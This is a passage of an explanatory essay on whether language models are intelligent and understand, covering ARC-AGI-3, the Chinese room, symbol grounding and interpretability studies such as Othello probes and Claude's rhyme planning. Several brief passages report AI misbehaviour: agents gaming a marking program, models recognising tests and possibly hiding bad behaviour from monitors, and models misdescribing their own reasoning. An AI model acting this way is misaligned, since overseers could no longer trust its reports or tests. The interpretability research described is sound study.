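The paradox is only a rough pattern, since some tasks, such as reading a printed number, are easy for both people and machines, and others, such as predicting next year's exchange rates, are hard for both. But it undermines the idea of a single scale of intelligence with rats near the bottom, cats above them and people at the top. If a system can be far better than people at mathematics and worse than a cat at jumping onto a shelf, "less intelligent than a cat" has no clear meaning until somebody decides how much each ability counts. Liberman made a similar point when he noted that cats can't summarise or fabricate news.

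### What do you do when you don't know?

LeCun's favourite definition, the one in the spirit of Piaget, avoids this difficulty by measuring how somebody handles new problems rather than any particular skill. According to The Decoder, he has also said that intelligence is essentially predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. A system can meet one definition and not the other. A chess program, for example, predicts and plans superbly but can't play a game whose rules it hasn't been given.

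François Chollet, a French computer scientist, worked out the first idea more fully in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form,

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{novelty of the task}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

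Suppose two players reach the same level at a new game, one after ten minutes and the other after 10,000 hours. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. A company can pay to give a system more practice, but the skill gained that way doesn't count as intelligence under the formula.

The cats in Thorndike's boxes did not do very well by either definition. When they didn't know what to do, they attacked everything within reach. But they learned how to escape within a few dozen attempts, far fewer than AI systems usually need.

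Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released a test in March 2026 that comes close to what LeCun asks for. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by pressing keys and seeing what changes. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. The foundation keeps the games in the main test secret so that a system can't memorise them.

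In March the best language models scored about 0.5%, which was strong evidence for LeCun's view. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. On 3 September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare models from different companies. Astra scored 99.9% with other software, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

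Astra clearly does something useful when it doesn't know the rules, which contradicts the claim that language models can only repeat what they have learned. But the result fits Chollet's definition less well than readers might think from the headline figure. Once the format was public, companies could train their models on any number of similar games, and that practice counts in the denominator of Chollet's formula. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of it took place. The foundation itself said it was not claiming Astra had reached general human intelligence.

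A good score on these games is also weak evidence of how well the player would do in a kitchen. In the games, each key does one thing, nothing slips or spills, and the player can stop to think for as long as it likes.

### Is LeCun right about the four abilities?

LeCun is wrong about reasoning in current models. In the 2024 interview he said that they only seem to reason while "regurgitating information they've already been trained on". That was debatable then, and it can't be true of the Riemann proof. He has himself said that cats don't do much reasoning, and the string experiment supports this. Models still make strange mistakes on easy questions, but a cat can't attempt those questions.

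Planning was a better example in 2023 than it is now. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested models on puzzles that required rearranging stacks of blocks one move at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third. In September 2024, a few weeks before the Wall Street Journal interview, OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 98%. When the researchers replaced the words for the moves with unrelated ones but kept the logic the same, o1-preview still solved 53%, while older models solved almost none. It solved only 24% of puzzles that needed 20 to 40 moves.

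Since then, agents have worked towards one goal for days, as in the attack on Hugging Face. In a lecture at Brown, LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). The agents in that attack did predict how the marking program would judge them, but wrongly.

There is less evidence that cats plan. In 1983, Bruno Poucet and colleagues found that cats choosing a route around a barrier considered the route's length and direction, and that their choice also depended on whether they could see the goal. Cats may plan a route of a few metres much faster and more reliably than a robot could, but models plan further ahead, at least on a computer.

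Memory is harder to judge, because cats and models remember in different ways. Cats forget some things quickly. When Sylvain Fiset and François Doré hid an object in front of cats and made them wait before searching, the cats' accuracy fell sharply within 30 seconds, though it was still above chance after a minute. Cats also remember some things without being trained to. In a 2017 study, Takagi and colleagues let cats eat from some bowls but not others, took the cats away for 15 minutes and brought them back. The cats spent more time exploring the bowls they had not eaten from.

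A language model can take in the text of several books at once and quote from any page. But a conversation doesn't change its weights, so by itself the model remembers nothing afterwards. Developers compensate by saving notes that the model can read next time, and OpenAI had already added such a feature to ChatGPT before the 2024 interview. The jump in Astra's score with different software suggests how much good note-keeping can achieve. Still, Thorndike's cat became quicker at escaping because practice had changed its brain, while a model that struggles with an unfamiliar task today will start tomorrow with the same weights and whatever it wrote down. LeCun is right that models lack this kind of memory, but if he means that products built on them can't remember anything, he is wrong.

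His argument is strongest on the physical world. The tests of 2024 and 2025 found models well behind children and adults, though newer models may have narrowed the gap, and no machine moves around a home nearly as easily as a cat. David McVea and Keir Pearson showed in 2006 how well cats keep track of their surroundings. They let cats step over a low obstacle with their front legs, stopped them there with food, and quietly lowered the obstacle out of the way. When the cats walked on, up to ten minutes later, they still lifted their hind legs high enough to clear the missing obstacle.

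## What would it take for a language model to understand?

The cats that stepped over an obstacle after it was gone knew something about obstacles, even though they had no word for them. A language model can write pages about obstacles, but many people doubt that it understands any of what it writes.

They do not all doubt the same thing. *Understanding* has no agreed, rigorous definition, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and people use it in at least four senses. Take lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues:

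1. Reference. A woman whose doctor has just mentioned lupus can ask her husband, "What is lupus?" She knows nothing about the disease, but her question is about lupus and not about measles.
2. Concept use. A medical student can apply the concept correctly. She knows that lupus isn't infectious and that a broken leg is not a symptom.
3. World model. A specialist can work out what will probably happen if a particular patient stops taking her tablets and spends a fortnight on a beach, even if no patient of his has ever done both.
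4. Conscious comprehension. A patient who hears the diagnosis in her own language has the experience of following it. In a language she doesn't speak, she hears only sounds.

A system can have one of these without the others. When the worried woman says "lupus", the word refers to the disease, although she can hardly use the concept. A weather forecasting program has a good world model of storms but presumably experiences nothing.

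### The man in the Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a program could answer no, although the story didn't include that detail. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) tried to refute this claim by imagining himself in the computer's place.

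Searle, who knew no Chinese, is locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside are sending him stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

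1. If running the right program is enough to understand Chinese, then anything that runs it will understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough.

Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, with its rule book and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block objected that his head might then contain something like two people, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese. The first could truthfully report that he understood no Chinese, but we would learn little from that about the second.

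Searle found that idea absurd, but his intuition may be a poor guide to a system this large. A language model with 100 billion weights does about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. If Searle did one a second without stopping, he would need more than 6,000 years for each token. That doesn't prove that anything in the room understands Chinese, but it makes it less surprising that the man doing the sums wouldn't notice if something did.

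Searle's example is mainly about conscious comprehension, since his evidence is what he would notice in himself. He also thinks it shows that the symbols refer to things only in the minds of people outside the room. But he grants from the start that the room uses concepts perfectly, so someone could agree with him completely and still expect to lose an argument with it. A rule book that can answer any question about restaurants must also contain, in some form, a good deal of information about how restaurants work.

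Searle accepted that a machine could think, because he regarded the brain as one, but he denied that running a program was enough. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Yet a simulation of a pocket calculator gives real answers to sums. Concept use and world models seem to be like arithmetic, in that a good enough imitation of them is the real thing. Conscious comprehension may be more like rain, in that simulating it doesn't produce it.

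### An answer for every conversation

Searle's room follows a fairly sophisticated program, but the machine Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) only looks up its replies. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of different hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagined a team that writes down every such conversation in which the machine's half makes sense, perhaps by deciding each time what his Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that starts with it and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that starts with those three lines, and so on.

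The machine could chat sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team that wrote the list had done all the thinking. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The list would be rather long. Block allowed for $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives

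$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block replied that he needed the machine only to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and this is fair. A published reply to him, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner workings, so the example doesn't establish his conclusion even as a point about definitions.

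Whoever is right about that, no real system can work like Block's machine. A table of all sums of two numbers of up to 20 digits would need $10^{40}$ entries, while the method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. If a small program gets every new 20-digit sum right, we can tell without inspecting it that it must contain a method of some kind. A language model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which is far too small for a list of conversations like Block's, so it has to work out most of its answers.

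### Parrots and predictors

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. They said a model stitches together pieces of language from its training text according to how often the pieces go together, without regard to what they mean.

Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that the idea that models store pieces of text and "pastiche them together" is "nonsense", as Buntz (2024) reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*. He is mostly right, since a model takes up far less space than the text it learns from, but models do memorise some passages and can repeat them word for word.

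Hinton traces his own account to a tiny model he built in 1985, with about 1,000 weights and 100 training examples. The examples were facts about two invented families, such as that Colin's father is James, and the model had to predict the name at the end of each one. It learned to represent each person by a few numerical features. Some of these came to stand for a person's generation and branch of the family, although nobody had told the model about either. It could then combine features to complete most of the handful of facts that Hinton had held back, instead of looking up a sentence.

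Today's models do this with thousands of features per word. Hinton compares words to Lego blocks that bend to suit their neighbours, according to Stellar Moments' *geoffrey hinton ai and our future*, a summary of one of his lectures. Each block has hands on long flexible arms, and gloves for other blocks' hands. Understanding a sentence means bending the blocks until the hands fit into the gloves. In "the bat flew out of the cave", the words "flew" and "cave" bend "bat" towards the animal, and in "she swung the bat", "swung" bends it towards the wooden bat. In the model, a word's shape is a long list of numbers called a vector, which the model repeatedly adjusts based on the surrounding words.

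This explains concept use well. Hinton also says that people understand language "in much the same way". That is a claim about brains, and the success of language models doesn't establish it.

He also argues that a system must understand what a sentence is about to predict the next word accurately. His former student Ilya Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel that ends with the words "the murderer is". The model has to follow the plot to predict the name. A physicist's essay in OhmyNews, *"잘 맞추니 이해했다?" 물리학자가 본 힌튼의 오만과 신념*, lays out the argument in three steps: good prediction requires a model of the world, language models predict well, and so they have such a model. The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so the weak point has to be the first.

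That step is false for narrow tests. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a test in which BERT had to choose the unstated assumption behind an argument. BERT scored up to 77%, nearly as well as untrained people. But words such as "not" tended to appear in the right answers, and when Niven and Kao made them equally common in right and wrong answers, BERT did no better than chance. Such shortcuts stop working when tests are varied enough or designed to defeat them. So Hinton's argument is good evidence that a system that predicts well across all kinds of text uses concepts and has some sort of world model, but it gives no reason to think the system has conscious comprehension.

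Models confidently make up false statements. Hinton said in Tenerife in October 2026 that this doesn't show a lack of understanding, since people also reconstruct memories and invent details, as ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reported. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car still understands what a car is. But if a model keeps inventing court cases, its world model of the law has gaps, however well it uses the word "court".

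### A dictionary without pictures

In Hinton's picture, words connect only to other words. Stevan Harnad had already explained in 1990 why this might not be enough. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could follow each word to more Chinese words, but never to an actual horse. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for.

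People sometimes decipher a script without a translation, as Michael Ventris did in 1952 with Linear B, which the Greeks used more than 3,000 years ago. But he could read Greek, and the language turned out to be an early form of it. He also knew what sheep and chariots were. Many scholars accepted his decipherment only after a newly found tablet showed the word he had read as "tripod" beside a drawing of one.

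Harnad's solution needs only a few such drawings. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by looking at them can learn "zebra" from a description. This leaves open whether language models have anything comparable to start from.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a model trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting the replies. One day it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders.

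The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" stand for, so it can only send something vague, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally a bear attacks her, and she begs for advice on making a weapon out of sticks, which the octopus can't give.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation,

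$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of things that speakers intend to communicate, and $M$ contains the pairs that belong together. "Open the window!" pairs with the speaker's wish to have the window open. To understand an expression is to work out the intention behind it. The octopus receives only members of $E$, so in their view it can never learn which intentions go with them, however long it listens.

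Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears, partly because they were trained on the large amount that people have written about them. Bender and Koller had already insisted that the quantity of text makes no difference, so they would presumably say that a model can give good advice without understanding it. They argued similarly that if a system learned to translate accurately from text alone, then accurate translation would not require understanding. This argument protects their thesis from almost any result, but it also makes the thesis much less interesting to someone who needs good advice.

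Their claim is also narrower than its reputation suggests, since it covers only systems trained solely to predict text. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from records of whether a conversation succeeded. Developers now train most leading models on images, people's ratings and the results of running programs, so the argument as stated no longer applies to those models.

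Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject it even for systems trained only on text. They object that the octopus story assumes reference determines meaning. "Unicorn" means something, although there are no unicorns for it to refer to. They favour the view that a concept's meaning is its role, the way it connects with other concepts. This is clearly true of a chess bishop. If one goes missing from the set, players can use a button instead, because a piece is a bishop because of how it moves and captures. On this view, nobody can tell from a model's training data whether it has meanings. Researchers would have to find out how its internal states relate to one another.

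### What could an octopus learn about coconuts?

"Coconut" seems less like "bishop", because no rule book determines how coconuts look or what they weigh. Suppose the octopus has read everything ever written about coconuts. It would learn that they are hairy, are about the size of a human head, float, contain liquid, and need a hard blow to crack. It would then be using the concept and have a fair part of a world model, because it could answer questions that nobody had answered in writing, such as whether a coconut would do more damage to a hut than a mango, whether a castaway could bail out a boat with half a shell, or whether a coconut that missed its target would drift back to the beach.

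Our octopus still might not recognise a coconut. Some octopuses in Indonesia carry halved coconut shells along the seabed and hide in them, as Julian Finn and colleagues reported in 2009. Ours could be sitting inside a coconut while reading about coconuts and not know that the two were connected. It might work this out by looking for something hard, round and hairy nearby, if it could learn what "hard", "round" and "hairy" feel like.

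Text alone can't teach a language model which side is left. Swapping "left" and "right" in everything ever written would leave the text just as consistent. The model could learn that people's hearts lie slightly towards the side opposite the hand most of them write with, but not which side that is. The writer Martin Gardner posed this as a problem about explaining "left" to distant aliens by radio. An experiment can solve it. In 1956 Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues found that radioactive cobalt in a magnetic field emits more electrons in one direction than in the other, which breaks the mirror symmetry. But the aliens would have to do the experiment themselves. Reading Wu's report wouldn't be enough, because at some point it relies on the words they are trying to learn.

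A single labelled picture of a left hand would also settle it, and the octopus could then make sense of everything it had read about left and right. Training a model on images as well as text mainly does the same thing. It connects words to how things look, so the model can apply what it already knows from reading. Images also supply details that few people write down, such as how the three dark spots on a coconut are arranged. With a camera and the right rules, Searle's room could point to the coconut, though Searle would say that the camera only gives the man inside more symbols to shuffle.

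Acting can reveal causes that pictures don't show. Say the islander reports that her catapult throws further whenever she uses the blue rope. The blue rope may be better, or she may use it only on dry days. If nobody wrote down the weather, the octopus can't find out which by rereading her messages, and photographs of the rope won't help much either. The islander can find out by trying both ropes on the same morning. The octopus can learn about many causes from experiments that people have written up, but it can't run new ones itself.

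Language models that work as agents do run experiments, though mostly on computers. An agent types a command to delete a file, checks, and finds the file gone. If its training rewards it for predicting and using such results, its word for a file is tied to files much as the islander's word for rope is tied to rope. Bender and Koller list computer file systems among the things that people's words can be about. On their own account, an agent could learn what "file" means even if it never learns what "coconut" means. LeCun's doubts about models in the physical world would not apply to an agent working with files.

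### Can a model borrow reference from people?

A model may not need any contact with coconuts for its word "coconut" to refer to them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from a theory that Saul Kripke made famous in the 1970s. Lucy has never met the mathematician Giuseppe Peano or seen his picture, and her only belief about him, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, is false. When she says "Peano", she still means him, because she got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) illustrates the general idea with the sentence "John is in Paris", where nobody could find out what "Paris" refers to by examining only the speaker.

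If that is how names work, Lucy's private knowledge does little to determine what she refers to, and a language model's ignorance may not matter either. Unlike an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano", the model is connected to Peano through its training text, which came from people who were talking about him.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that Lucy, unlike a model, intends to talk about the man whom other people call Peano, however little she knows about him. The disagreement is therefore about whether a word needs such an intention behind it. A recorded announcement at a railway station can refer to Platform 4 although the loudspeaker intends nothing, but someone at the railway company meant it to. Often nobody has meant the particular sentence that a language model writes. In any case, borrowed reference is a modest achievement, since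 Lucy has it even though her only belief about Peano is wrong.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that some models acquire their own connection to the world through training. It draws on an idea from the philosophy of biology. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept our ancestors alive. Suppose that people check a model's answers about Australia against the facts and reward the correct ones. Training then preserves whatever internal states help the model answer correctly about Canberra. The paper argues that these states can be about Canberra in their own right, because training preserved them for getting the facts right. It adds that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

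The idea is plausible when raters check. When they reward whatever sounds good, as some of ChatGPT's users did with GPT-4o, the same reasoning suggests that the states are about what pleases people. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what we gain from this kind of grounding if it isn't meant as evidence of understanding. We gain reference, which is what Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to explain. Whether the model can use the concept or experiences anything is a separate question. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) is more cautious about reference. It argues that if models can refer to things at all, they do so only through the relations among their vectors, which would bring reference closer to the conceptual roles of Piantadosi and Hill.

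Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that thinking doesn't require senses. He describes "pure thinkers", possible beings that have never sensed anything but can still think, for instance about numbers, logic or their own existence. Unlike Piantadosi and Hill, he holds that such thoughts would be true or false of the world in the full sense. A pure thinker would still lack a lot of knowledge, including what red looks like. Chalmers doesn't conclude that language models think, but his argument removes one reason for being sure that they can't.

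### Which meanings leave room for evidence?

Concept use is the easiest to test, because a tester can always invent new questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a reference that praises a colleague only for always being on time. Language models can infer that the writer has a low opinion of him. A sceptic who suspects the model is using a shortcut can write questions on which the shortcut fails, as Niven and Kao did. If the model keeps answering correctly, the sceptic should eventually accept that it can use the concept, whatever else it lacks.

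Testers can check an AI's world model by asking it what would happen if something changed, then comparing its answer with what does happen. This works even if the system understands the subject better than we do. A forecaster with a better world model of the weather will get more forecasts right, and a farmer can count the correct ones without knowing any physics. Hinton expects AI to understand things that people never will, "just as rats will never understand prime numbers", and says that when a far superior AI tells us something is true, we had better believe it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who shared the stage with him, put more emphasis on ways of checking the answers.

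Block's machine shows that good answers alone can mislead, so researchers also look inside the model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) suggests three levels of understanding that experiments could test for. At the lowest level, a model has a single internal feature that responds to one thing in its many forms, such as a city's name, its nickname and a description of its skyline. At the next, it connects such features into facts and keeps track of them as they change. At the highest, it learns a compact mechanism that links the facts and stops relying on memorising them, like a pupil who learns to carry instead of reciting sums.

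An experiment can test whether a robot uses a concept, for example by checking whether it picks up the coconut when asked, but more experiments won't settle whether a model's words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree with *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* about every weight in a model, every text in its training and every sentence it will ever write, and still disagree about whether its word "Peano" refers to Peano. They need a better theory of reference to resolve that disagreement.

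If understanding requires conscious comprehension, the case that language models understand is at its weakest, at least for now. Hinton said in June 2026 that he believes AI models are already conscious. His reason, in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, was that researchers describe a model as "aware" that it is being tested, and in everyday speech "aware" means conscious. But a smoke alarm is "aware" of smoke in much the same loose sense, and critics answered that a model can detect a test without experiencing anything. The writer Ted Chiang compared belief in a conscious language model to mistaking a convincing deepfake for the real thing.

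Asking a model whether it consciously understands doesn't help, because it has learned from the writing of conscious people and may describe the experience of understanding whether or not it has any. Searle thought we credit a dog with a mind because its behaviour makes no sense to us otherwise and because it is made of much the same stuff as we are. A language model isn't made of that stuff, and it learned its behaviour from us. People who are certain that models consciously understand can make exactly the same predictions about what a model will do next as people who are certain that models never will.

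## What do experiments show about understanding in language models?

Researchers test a language model's concepts and world model in two ways. They change the task and check whether the model still succeeds, or they look inside the model for a representation of the subject and check whether the model uses it.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes through New York. Nearly every turn in its directions was possible, but when the researchers reconstructed the map that the directions implied, they found streets that don't exist, some of which ran over the top of others. They also tested the model with 1% of the streets closed. A driver with an accurate map could have found a detour, but the model's accuracy fell to 67%.

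### How to look inside a model

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at every step. A probe is a small separate program trained to identify one fact from those numbers. To find out whether a model represents tense, for example, researchers could collect the numbers it produces for thousands of sentences, label each set "past" or "present", train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest.

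A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. For example, a probe may detect the tense of a sentence from a model's internal numbers even if the model never uses the tense. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from simpler information in those numbers, so its success doesn't prove that the model had computed the answer.

Researchers therefore intervene by changing the numbers until the probe reads "past" instead of "present", then letting the model continue the text. If the model now writes "yesterday" where it would have written "today", it was using that representation.

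### A board that nobody described

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both tools on a small language model that had learned the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a disc changes colour when it is trapped in a line between two of the opponent's discs. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

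Researchers trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of symbols. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. Its only task was to predict a legal next move. On new games, it predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, failed only 0.02% of the time.

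Their best probe misjudged whether a square was empty, black or white 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board. On an untrained copy of the model, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time, so the low error rate depended on what the model had learned in training.

In each of 2,000 positions, the researchers then altered the model's numbers until the probe read one square differently, and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Judged against that board, the model's original predictions had about 2.6 errors per position, and its predictions after the change had about 0.1. Half of the altered positions could never arise in a real game, so the model can't have memorized the right moves for them.

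Simpler probes had failed on this model, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, showed that a simple probe works well if it looks for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", because the model represents the board from the point of view of the player about to move. Researchers can miss a representation by looking for it in their own terms. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, some from 2024, and found that they also learn the layout of the board.

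### Claude plans a rhyme

The model in the original Othello experiment could handle only that one small game. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released by Anthropic in October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for part of this model from 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They used the substitute to form a hypothesis about how the model reached an answer, then tested the hypothesis by intervening in the model itself.

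Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin". The researchers found that features for Texas were active along the way. When they replaced these with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This shows that the model used Texas as an intermediate step and didn't rely only on a memorised connection, although the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside.

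The model writes poems one word at a time, but it can start working out a rhyme before it begins the line. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before it wrote "His". When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. In a poem about boxes of books, for example, it described shelves as "vibrant and green".

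The researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The examples show that a language model can plan ahead and reason in steps, but not how often Claude does either.

### The words that Claude has in mind

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers confirmed both findings on newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured which changes to the model's internal numbers made it more likely to say that word, immediately or later, averaging over 1,000 texts. They could then list the words the model was disposed to say at any moment, even if it never said them.

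When Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list contained "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a test of 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When they replaced a planned rhyme, "fight", with "light", the phrase changed from "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the plan had also determined the word before the rhyme.

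If a model has a single concept of France, rather than separate mechanisms for each kind of sentence about France, then swapping that concept for another should change all its answers about the country. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for each question, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But in 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers, perhaps because the method doesn't detect how the model represents small numbers.

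Another experiment shows that reading a model's numbers isn't enough to tell how the model uses them. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared on the list whatever it had to do next. After the researchers swapped it for "French", Claude named French as the language of the passage and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently used one representation to answer questions about the language and something else to write in it.

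These lists could help overseers detect Hinton's "Volkswagen effect". When Claude recognised that it was being tested, the lists sometimes included "fake" or "fictional", even if it wrote nothing like that in its answer. However, the researchers warn that a model might carry out well-practised bad behaviour without any sign of it in the lists, just as Claude wrote Spanish without using the word "Spanish".

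Anthropic was studying its own models, but Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work. In their *External commentary* (2026), they called the work a landmark but urged caution about comparisons with the human mind, partly because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

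### Perfect orbits and nonsensical gravity

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why, with a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The same law also explains tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

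Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of gravity by itself. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it already used gravity to predict orbits.

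The model did badly. When the researchers looked for formulas to fit its answers in five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In three of the five, the force did not depend on the distance between the planet and its sun. The task was possible, because a simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities led them to Newton's law every time.

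This is a good counterexample to the idea that accurate prediction requires understanding the underlying causes. But the model had little reason to learn about force. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse, and Kepler's rules were enough to predict it. The network's design may matter too. In 2023 another group recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network that had his laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the cause of the failure as still unclear and investigates how a model's design affects what it learns.

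Vafa and colleagues also tested the large language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force at ten of them, but didn't tell it the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the remaining positions were poor, although models like these can recite Newton's law. A model that recognised gravity could have filled in each orbit from a single value, because force multiplied by squared distance stays constant along an orbit. The test was small, and all three models are more than a year old.

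The same researchers also trained one type of model on Othello, then trained it further to draw the board. Its drawings often contained mistakes but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The model had learned as much of the board as its original task required. Learning the game still helped with new tasks. Another model, trained to judge which colour had more discs, was right 96% of the time if it had learned the game first and 75% if it hadn't. So a model can represent most of a board, as Li and colleagues found, and still make only partial use of that representation when it learns something new.

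### Right definitions, wrong examples

Exams often ask for definitions because people who can define a concept can usually apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, tested whether the same is true of language models. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

The researchers gave seven models 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, then had to use the ones they had defined. Their failure rate was 55% at judging whether an example fitted a concept, 40% at writing an example and 40% at editing one. The researchers scaled the 55% figure so that guessing would score 100%, so it corresponds to being wrong on about 28% of yes-or-no questions.

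In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when researchers asked whether the word rhymed, it answered no. A person might fail to find a rhyme, but would be unlikely to offer a word they could tell didn't rhyme.

A model can also do a task correctly but misdescribe how it did it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimates that the total is near 92, another works out that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately. An overseer therefore can't find out how a model reached a decision just by asking it.

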